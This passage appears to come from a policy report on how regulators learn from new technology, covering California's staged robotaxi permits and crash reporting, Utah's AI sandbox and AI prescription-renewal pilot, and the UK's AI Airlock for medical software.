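The application figures show what firms want to build, but not how well their products work or what the FCA has learned from testing them. The four stablecoin firms had a published draft to test, which the FCA could revise line by line. Firms using AI often ask instead how existing rules on governance, accountability and data apply to their product. The FCA will usually answer with guidance for one firm, which other firms may never see.

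## Automated vehicles: staged permits and crash reports

A firm that tests a payment app in the FCA's sandbox puts its own customers at risk and can compensate them if the test goes wrong. A company that tests a driverless car also endangers pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who never agreed to take part. California therefore grants permission in stages, and each stage produces evidence for the next. The federal government does not license driverless cars before they go on the road, but since 2021 it has required companies to report their crashes.

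### California's ladder of permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether automated vehicles may use public roads. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates private passenger transport. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the stricter rules the department adopted in April 2026. These rules did not change the CPUC's requirements.

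| Stage | Who grants it | What a maker of cars must do first | Main data it must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Describe its safety case | Miles, collisions, system failures, hard braking |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | Drive 50,000 test miles with a driver | Miles, collisions, hard braking, vehicles that get stuck |
| Deployment without a driver | DMV | Drive another 50,000 test miles with no driver | Miles and stuck vehicles every quarter, and collisions |
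| Robotaxi rides | CPUC | Hold the matching DMV permit | Details of trips |

The commission has its own steps within the last stage. A company in the commission's pilot programme may carry passengers but needs a further permit to charge them.

California did not allow automated heavy trucks until 2026, and it requires companies to drive them 500,000 miles at each testing stage. Companies may drive most of those miles in other states if they supply the same reports.

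A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The DMV asks for a description of the evidence because the full record may be long and highly technical. It may also consult outside experts. It grants a deployment permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define that phrase (Covington, *California's New AV Regulations Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026), so the decision depends heavily on officials' judgement.

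Regulators also widen permission in steps after deployment. A company that wants to operate in a new area, on a new type of road or at different hours must apply again and usually drive another 25,000 test miles. In November 2025 the DMV enlarged the area in which Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, could operate. Waymo still needed the commission's approval before it could carry passengers in San Diego, CBS News reported.

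A testing permit lasts two years. A deployment permit has no end date, so the DMV relies on the quarterly reports and on its power to intervene. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the agency reduce a company's fleet, shrink its operating area, shorten its hours or require a test driver in the car again. If officials could only revoke a permit, they might hesitate to act on a moderate problem.

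### Why California stopped counting disengagements

For about a decade, companies testing in California also had to report every "disengagement". *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined this as switching off the automated system because it had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. Journalists and investors ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

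In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219. Six events are too few to show that Baidu's system was better. If disengagements follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval for Baidu's rate runs from about one every 8,000 miles to one every 49,000.

Counting how often drivers intervened would not have compared companies fairly, even over more miles. A company that told its drivers to intervene at the first doubt looked worse than one that let them wait, so the measure discouraged caution. Companies that tested on quiet suburban roads also looked better than those that tested in city centres. The count became meaningless once the driver left the car, when the public most needed a measure of safety.

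The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a takeover only if it was a response to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. They also report hard braking during tests, and any driverless vehicle that gets stuck and needs someone to move it.

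This is a regulator learning about its own rule, but the companies it regulates had asked for the change. The narrower definition may miss a takeover in which nothing malfunctioned but the software misjudged what a cyclist would do. Hard braking is less open to interpretation because the car's instruments measure it. Data on stuck vehicles fill another gap. An analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee quotes a comment about San Francisco that many people would not think to call 911 about a stuck vehicle, so official records missed these cases.

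### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets national vehicle standards and orders recalls. Before 2021 it learned of most crashes involving automated driving too late or not at all, because its older reporting rules covered few incidents and relied on quarterly reports. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers fully automated driving and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises.

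The agency amended the order in April 2025, and the changes took effect that June.

| Subject | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Other crashes of automated vehicles | Report all of them | Report them if, for example, damage probably exceeds $1,000 |
| Driver-assistance crash whose only notable result is a tow | Report | No report |
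| Month with no crashes | Report that there were none | No report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the reasons. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, yet the agency often did not begin its follow-up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most serious crashes. NHTSA estimates that the new version takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The change makes trends harder for researchers to interpret, since a company's crash count may now fall only because some minor crashes no longer qualify.

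Crash reports can reveal that automated vehicles are repeating the same kinds of mistake, even without data on how many miles they have driven. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into the path of other vehicles or hit objects that partly blocked the lane. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update the software.

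The reports cannot show which company is safest, because companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes than its competitors only because its vehicles travel many more miles. Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. An automated taxi sends detailed data to its operator almost at once, while the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may hear about a crash only if the owner complains.

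Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files federal reports. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them at intersections, and automated cars have 20 over the same distance, three of them at intersections. The share at intersections falls from 30 to 15 per cent, which correctly suggests that the automated cars are especially good there. But the share would also fall, to about 18 per cent, if they were no better than human drivers at intersections and twice as bad everywhere else.

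California's 2026 rules require companies to report their miles to the DMV every quarter, which provides the missing data needed to calculate crash rates. Companies must also give the DMV a complete copy of each federal crash report, including details that they may ask NHTSA to keep from the public. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements will still apply in California.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

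Even with perfect data on miles and crashes, rare events take a long time to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet with the same rate would have an expected 1.09 × *m* / 100 million deaths over *m* miles. The chance of no deaths is *e* raised to the power of minus that number.

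To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, a regulator needs a result that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would achieve by luck only 5 per cent of the time. The chance of such a fleet having no deaths is *e* to the power of minus the expected number of deaths, which equals 0.05 when about 3.0 deaths are expected. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive roughly 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

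More common outcomes need far less driving.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The test is also hard for a safe fleet to pass. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a fifth of the human rate would have a 55 per cent chance. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company whose cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have to drive them about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving it.

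By this standard, the 100,000 miles California requires before driverless deployment provide almost no evidence about deaths or injuries. At the rates in the table, human drivers would cover that distance without a reported injury more than nine times in ten. Those miles can reveal a system that fails often, and they give the DMV some failures and hard stops to study.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Companies often update the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Regulators cannot wait for proof about death rates before allowing deployment, because only large-scale deployment produces enough miles.

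### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Waymo is the only American company with enough driverless miles for a detailed comparison. It had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about two deaths over 200 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would not have met the 95 per cent test. It is also unclear which deaths to count. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone.

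Researchers have therefore concentrated on injuries, airbag deployments and insurance claims. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published two comparisons of its vehicles with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They took crash counts from the federal reports and mileage from Waymo. They built the human benchmark from police databases for similar vehicles and roads in the same places, then corrected it for unreported crashes.

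| Waymo's miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% | – |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% | – |
| 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| 56.7 million | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76–98% |

The second study, which ran to January 2025, sorted crashes into eleven types. It also found significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no type in which Waymo was significantly worse.

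Insurance claims provide a different kind of evidence because they do not depend on whether anyone called the police. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with those of the general driving population. They found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from having newer vehicles. The 92 per cent figure is based on two injury claims, where about 26 would have been expected. If the 26 is treated as exact, two claims are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 72 to 99 per cent.

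The choice of benchmark can matter more than the statistical uncertainty. In the 7.1-million-mile study, Waymo had about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, about 80 per cent below the human benchmark of 2.80. The national injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used is 0.77 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be only about 20 per cent below that. The higher benchmark is fairer because city streets have more crashes per mile than the country as a whole, the national figure leaves out unreported crashes, and the study counted every vehicle involved in a crash. But each adjustment required a judgement by Waymo's own researchers.

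There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. Crash reports and insurance data, which come from separate sources, both show large reductions, and federal law penalises companies for leaving out crashes. The evidence is much more limited for freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public only in November 2025, and it doesn't cover other companies' cars.

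### The Cruise crash of October 2023

All of these comparisons rely on what companies report. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

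Cruise employees knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but they played a video instead of mentioning it. The DMV later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video and that staff had relied on it to show the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

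The omission made the crash look like an accident that a human driver had caused and a robotaxi could hardly have avoided. Regulators needed the last 20 feet to see that the software of every Cruise car had a fault, which the company recalled 950 vehicles to correct.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Later financial penalties were small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions.

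| Authority | Penalty in 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false report, which Cruise admitted |

Losing the permit harmed Cruise far more than the fines did. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The DMV had rarely used this power. At the time of the Assembly committee's analysis, it had acted against only Cruise and Pony.ai, whose test car had hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021.

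California's 2026 rules make it easier to check a company's account of a crash. Cars must record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, companies must keep the data for three years, and the DMV can demand the data and camera footage. The DMV can also suspend a permit over incorrect or misleading information in any submission, including routine data reports. At the federal level, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. These measures work best when an outsider has some reason to doubt the report. In the Cruise case, the injured woman and the firefighters who freed her were also witnesses, and without them regulators might have learned the truth much later.

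### Texas and the United Kingdom

Texas took a much lighter approach. A 2017 law allowed driverless vehicles on its roads if they were insured, could obey traffic law and carried a recording device, and it barred cities from adding their own rules. No state agency had to approve the vehicles or collect their mileage. A 2025 law requires companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless services, but applicants mostly certify that their own vehicles meet the conditions. The state can withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

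Texas's approach let companies start and expand quickly, and gave Texans access to a service that, at least in Waymo's case, appears safer than human drivers. It also left the state with little evidence of its own. The investigation of Avride in Dallas and Austin, for example, was federal. Comparing crash rates in Texas and California would not show whose rules work better, because the companies, roads and weather differ too.

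The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than California in defining how safe automated vehicles must be. The government must write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than the average for all drivers, which includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or texting. Ministers must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform. The Act creates specialist inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent similar ones, without assigning blame, much as the US National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation.

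The Act also addresses the problem that the Cruise case exposed by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information. The offence is more serious if someone later dies or is badly hurt as a result. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for small pilots of driverless taxis and buses before then. There is therefore no crash record under the law yet, and officials still have to decide how to measure careful and competent driving.

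### American rules in late 2026

California used its power to impose narrower restrictions soon after adopting it. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several of its cars drove onto sections closed for construction, and began to resume them in July, starting in Phoenix. In the autumn, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of incidents in construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo's good record on city streets could not show whether its cars handled closed freeway lanes safely.

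Other parts of the Californian system are in dispute. The DMV issued its first permits to test driverless trucks to Aurora and Kodiak in August, days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa (2026), *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga (2026)) reports that local officials want more say over where the vehicles go, particularly after an incident at a San Diego trolley station. Police have been able since July to issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars, and local emergency officials can order fleets out of an area. From 2028, a new state law will allow fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK (2026), *California Robotaxi Law 2028*).

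Federal policy on automated vehicles has become less restrictive. In 2025 the Department of Transportation widened a programme that exempts automated vehicles from certain standards so that it also covered vehicles built in the United States (Mayer Brown, 2025). In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). A pedal is of little use in a car that no human will drive, so the requirement resembles the casting factor, an old rule whose original reason no longer applies.

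NHTSA is at an earlier stage with rules for how the automated system itself should drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on such requirements in July 2026. An entry in the federal list of planned rules, published by the White House budget office (OMB), describes a first step in which NHTSA would ask the public how to assess automated driving. The agency expects eventually to require objective, repeatable tests of specific driving skills and to choose measures that predict and track safety.

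Until then, the crash order remains the main federal source of evidence. It runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA has announced plans to replace it with a permanent rule (Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*). Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory reports are essential to the agency's work. A permanent rule could also require companies to report their mileage, which would let NHTSA calculate each company's crash rate in every state.

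## AI in mental health care: Utah's learning laboratory and the UK's AI Airlock

Bad advice from a chatbot to a distressed person can be harder to detect than a robotaxi crash, because it may leave only a transcript that the user and the company can read. Regulators of mental health software therefore have to look for harm deliberately. Utah and the United Kingdom do this differently. Utah's AI office can relax state law for a company in return for safeguards and data. The UK's medicines regulator tests products with their makers but leaves every legal requirement in place.

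### Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy

Utah's legislature passed its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in March 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* contrasts the Act's focus on state expertise and experimentation with laws that impose broad duties on companies. The Act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the Department of Commerce, and the office runs a research programme called the Learning Laboratory.

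The office periodically sets a "learning agenda" of topics to study. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), it may consult agencies, industry, universities in the state and other knowledgeable bodies. It must consider whether the people it consults have relevant experience and know about AI technology and policy, but it need not include a clinician or a patient, even on health topics. By 30 November each year, it reports its findings to a legislative committee and recommends new laws. Unlike the UK's FCA, which can rewrite its own rules after a sandbox test, Utah's office usually has to persuade the legislature to change the law.

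A company that fears its product may break a state law can apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement". It must show that it has the skill and money to run the test, that it has a plan to monitor risks, and that the test is suitably limited in scale. It must also show "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". The agreement sets out which law the state will relax and how. The company may get a cure period (time to correct a violation before any penalty), lower fines, or permission to operate despite a rule. In return it accepts limits on its users, safeguards, disclosures to consumers, reporting duties and regular audits. An agreement lasts up to 12 months. The office can extend it twice, for three years in all, and can end it at any time for any reason.

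The legislature amended the Act in 2026. A company can now ask for a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how a law applies to its product. The amendment also changed one of the laboratory's purposes from encouraging the "development" of AI (Utah Code, *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program*, 2024) to encouraging its "responsible deployment".

### From the first topic to a chatbot law

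The office opened in July 2024 with mental health chatbots as its first topic. Its head, Zach Boyd, told Axios (*Utah leads multistate push to regulate AI in health care*, 2024) that chatbots were controversial partly because some "seem like they're ready to go". Utah allows only licensed professionals to provide mental health therapy, and companies could not easily tell when a chatbot had moved from encouragement to therapy. One mental health company told TechBuzz News (2024) that it welcomed the laboratory because being open with the state would give it a chance to shape policy, when it might have expected only more restrictions.

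The first agreement, signed on 2 December 2024, was with ElizaChat, which makes an app to support teenage students' mental wellness. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company had to create a procedure for passing severe cases to trusted adults. If the app held a conversation that requires a therapist's licence, the company would have 30 days to correct the problem.

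In March 2025 Utah's legislature passed House Bill 452, which took effect that May. It covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those between a patient and a therapist, if the supplier presents them as therapy or a reasonable person would think they provide it.

| Concern | What the 2025 law requires or offers |
|---|---|
| Users may think they are talking to a person | The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever a user asks |
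| Users reveal intimate information | Suppliers may not sell or share identifiable health information or users' messages, with narrow exceptions, or use the messages to target advertising |
| Suppliers do not know where support ends and therapy begins | A supplier has a defence against a charge of unlicensed practice if it files and follows a written safety policy |

The safety policy must involve licensed therapists in the chatbot's development and include a procedure for users at risk of physical harm. The law thus offers every supplier a version of the agreement that previously only ElizaChat had, with some protection from the licensing rules in return for safeguards.

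ElizaChat's app could not have contributed much evidence to this law, because only about three months passed between the agreement and the vote. The office must have relied mainly on existing research and what experts and companies told it. That is enough for some of the provisions. It doesn't take a trial to decide that a chatbot should disclose that it is software, or that advertisers should not see what a user tells it about depression.

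Another provision requires a supplier using the defence to test its chatbot to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist, but hardly any evidence exists for that comparison. Britain similarly holds automated vehicles to the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. Police record road crashes, but no comparable count exists of harm done in therapy, so a supplier and the state could disagree about whether a chatbot had passed.

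### Prescription renewals by AI

Later agreements went further into medicine. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists one with Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions, followed in January 2026 by one with Doctronic. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, which normally only a licensed professional may do. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis first published in JAMA Health Forum.

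A patient confirms their identity on a website and answers a chatbot's questions about medicines and medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment. Patients pay $4. The agreement published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) requires Doctronic to tell users at the start that they are dealing with generative AI and how their data will be used.

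Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that, in the pilot, a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Reviewers then sample about 10 per cent of prescriptions.

The first results appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A summary reposted by Human Progress adds that at least one of two doctors agreed in 97 per cent. If two doctors reviewed each case and the 91 per cent is an average over all their reviews, both agreed in about 85 per cent of cases (2 × 91 − 97), only one agreed in 12 per cent and neither did in 3 per cent.

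| What happened to 100 typical requests | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, both doctors agreed | 61 |
| AI recommended renewal, one doctor agreed | 9 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, rightly | 19 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, too cautiously | 9 |

Doctors disagreed with each other much more often than they both disagreed with the system, so some of the disagreement reflects ordinary differences in medical judgement. But two in every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that neither doctor supported, and those patients would receive the drug once the system works alone. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed it. The state has since begun an independent review.

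The figures measure agreement between doctors and the system, not patients' health. About three months after launch, a status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the risks from disagreements between doctors and the system as at most "minor-to-moderate". The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits, which it planned to measure in later phases. It also noted possible weaknesses that outside testers had found when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. Incident reports are more likely to reveal a dangerous drug interaction than a patient who stays on an unsuitable dose for a year. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened to similar patients who asked a doctor, or who ran out of medicine because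 they could not reach one.

Checking 250 renewals in each class is a reasonable way to find frequent errors, but it can easily miss rare ones. If the doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level that Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars. Sampling afterwards can also miss rare errors. If the system issues 10,000 renewals and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, about ten patients would be affected, and a 10 per cent sample would have roughly a one-in-three chance of missing all ten.

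### The dispute with the doctors

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the office to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, made up of doctors and physician assistants, had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects or notice that a drug has stopped working. The American College of Physicians added that when a patient requests a refill, the doctor may discover that the patient's condition is getting worse.

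According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the office replied that doctors still reviewed every recommendation in the first phase. That answers the board's concern about immediate danger, but not its complaint about being left out. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report from July, found that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. The company expected to move soon to renewals without a doctor. Its executives would not tell the reporter whether they had sought permission from the FDA, whose requirements Utah cannot waive.

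By October 2026 the programme had expanded to include pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

On 24 November the office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. The draft would allow an AI system to act before a clinician reviews its decision only under a mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive liability for malpractice. It would treat whoever controls such a system, including its developer, as a health care provider whom patients can sue. It also defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before that output reaches the patient, so checking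 a sample of outputs would not count.

Doctronic's planned later phase, with its 10 per cent sample, would therefore stay inside the sandbox. Agreements can last at most three years, so the legislature would eventually have to decide whether to create a permanent route. The draft follows some of the doctors' criticisms, but the office has not shown which parts, if any, are based on data from the pilots.

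### How the AI Airlock works

In the UK, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The rules for medical devices come largely from EU law and mostly suit devices that behave the same way each time, which a system built on a language model may not do. In April 2024 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which applies those rules, set up a sandbox called the AI Airlock. Companies bring a product and a regulatory problem, and work with MHRA staff and outside experts to find out how well the current rules deal with it. When the MHRA announced the first products, it made clear that selection did not mean approval.

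The agency chose five products for the pilot, but one, a tool for predicting risk in people with chronic lung disease, was withdrawn. Another suggests treatments to clinicians from a verified body of medical knowledge and gives no answer if it finds too little information. The MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* page explains that the agency wanted to know whether this design had regulatory advantages over an ordinary language model. The agency published the four case studies and an outside evaluation in October 2025, but not as formal guidance.

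The MHRA received 51 applications for the second phase of the AI Airlock, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and accepted seven. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes what the agency asked about each one.

| Product | What it does | A question the Airlock asked |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Turns consultations into clinical notes | When does note-taking start to influence diagnosis? |
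| Nu and Aegis | Talk to and monitor people losing weight | When does wellness support become a medical device? |
| Safe Summarisation | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | Can a national health data platform monitor the tool in use? |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How should a company monitor performance when patients are few? |
| DeepX AI | Assesses skin lesions for cancer | How can monitoring detect bias across skin tones? |
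| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How can laboratories measure accuracy consistently? |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How should a company manage updates and retraining? |

In the most informative test, the maker of TORTUS compared the product with and without guardrails (extra controls on the model's output) in real and simulated consultations. The share of real notes containing material outside the product's intended purpose fell from about 39 per cent without guardrails to about 20 per cent with them. One control, designed to stop users from manipulating the system, worked well in simulation but made no significant difference in practice, because real clinicians were not trying to manipulate it. A regulator who relied on the simulation would therefore have overrated that control.

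The other main findings came from workshops. When experts discussed intended purpose in the abstract, they gave weight to disclaimers and careful wording, but when they saw how a particular product worked, they judged it mostly by its functions. For Nu and Aegis, features that seemed low-risk separately, such as remembering a user's history and tailoring advice to a condition, together made the product look like a medical device. Participants also expected clinicians to check an accurate tool less carefully as they grew used to it. Doctors in Utah's pilot who approve nearly every renewal may likewise start to read them less closely.

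These findings are better documented than Utah's, but they cannot show whether patients are safer. Four of the seven products took part only in simulations. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the agency advised on the tests and that the companies ran them and analysed the results. The TORTUS test compared two versions of the software and had no group of patients treated without it. The independent evaluation found that participants were satisfied with the process and wanted the lessons turned into clearer guidance.

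That has begun. The Airlock's recommendations included guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a maker agrees in advance which updates it may make without a new assessment. A National Commission on AI in healthcare, which drew on the Airlock's work, published 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October. According to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), draft guidance on managing changes will be published by December, and a consultation on how to classify AI devices will follow next year. The government will also explore staged authorisation, which could let the health service use promising tools earlier under close supervision. It is hard to tell how much of this the sandbox caused, because the commission also consulted widely.

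### The Mental Health Airlock

None of the seven products was a therapy chatbot. On 23 November 2026 the MHRA opened a separate AI in Mental Health Airlock with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to use. The health charity Wellcome funds the wider programme. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37 per cent of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Clinicians and people who have had mental health conditions will help examine what evidence of safety and effectiveness should be provided for such products.

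Companies can apply until 22 January 2027, and there are no results yet. According to Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026), taking part does not waive any device requirement or establish that a product works. NICE will also be able to test new evaluation methods without affecting its live decisions.

The Airlock may miss much of what people use, because the MHRA has no authority over chatbots that are not medical devices. General-purpose assistants usually have no stated medical purpose, even if people regularly confide in them. Utah's test of what a reasonable person would believe covers somewhat more, but it probably leaves out most general-purpose assistants too.

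### Learning before there is an AI law

Some scholars argue that sandboxes are most useful where no comprehensive AI law exists. Officials can then learn what a technology does, and which rules might work, before companies and agencies have adapted to any particular rules. Once a legislature has settled the main rules, a sandbox can mostly test how products fit them. Early learning matters most for governments with few technical experts, which otherwise depend on what developers choose to tell them. Colombia's data protection authority, for example, ran an AI sandbox without a national AI law and issued the country's first guidelines on AI and personal data in 2024.

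Utah's experience partly supports this argument, since the state had a chatbot law within a year of opening its office, without first passing a comprehensive AI law. But that speed came from consultation, which doesn't require the power to waive rules. Sandboxes elsewhere have also been slow to produce evidence. Scholars who examined six of them, in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, found no final reports and no experiments that compared one rule with another.

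The main objection is that existing laws still apply where there is no AI law. Utah already allowed only licensed professionals to prescribe, and the office relaxed that rule for Doctronic, which had to show only potential benefits. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts told the Associated Press that they did not oppose AI prescribing but wanted it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Defenders can reply that a company cannot prove how a system performs with real patients until real patients use it, and that the present process also fails people who cannot get an appointment.

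The reply is convincing for the first phase, in which a doctor authorises every renewal and the added risk is small, but it is much weaker for the next phase. The office could use its existing powers to make moving to that phase conditional on evidence. For example, it could set in advance the error rate that would stop the pilot, have doctors unconnected with the company judge the cases, and randomly assign eligible requests to the AI or to a doctor. Comparing missed doses, side effects and hospital visits in the two groups over the following year would show whether patients who used the AI did better or worse.

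## The EU AI Act: learning provisions inside a law already passed

Unlike Utah, which opened its AI office before it had any general law on AI, the European Union passed its law first. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 with detailed duties for companies. Many of the sandboxes and technical standards that would show how those duties work in practice are still missing.

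### Duties first, evidence later

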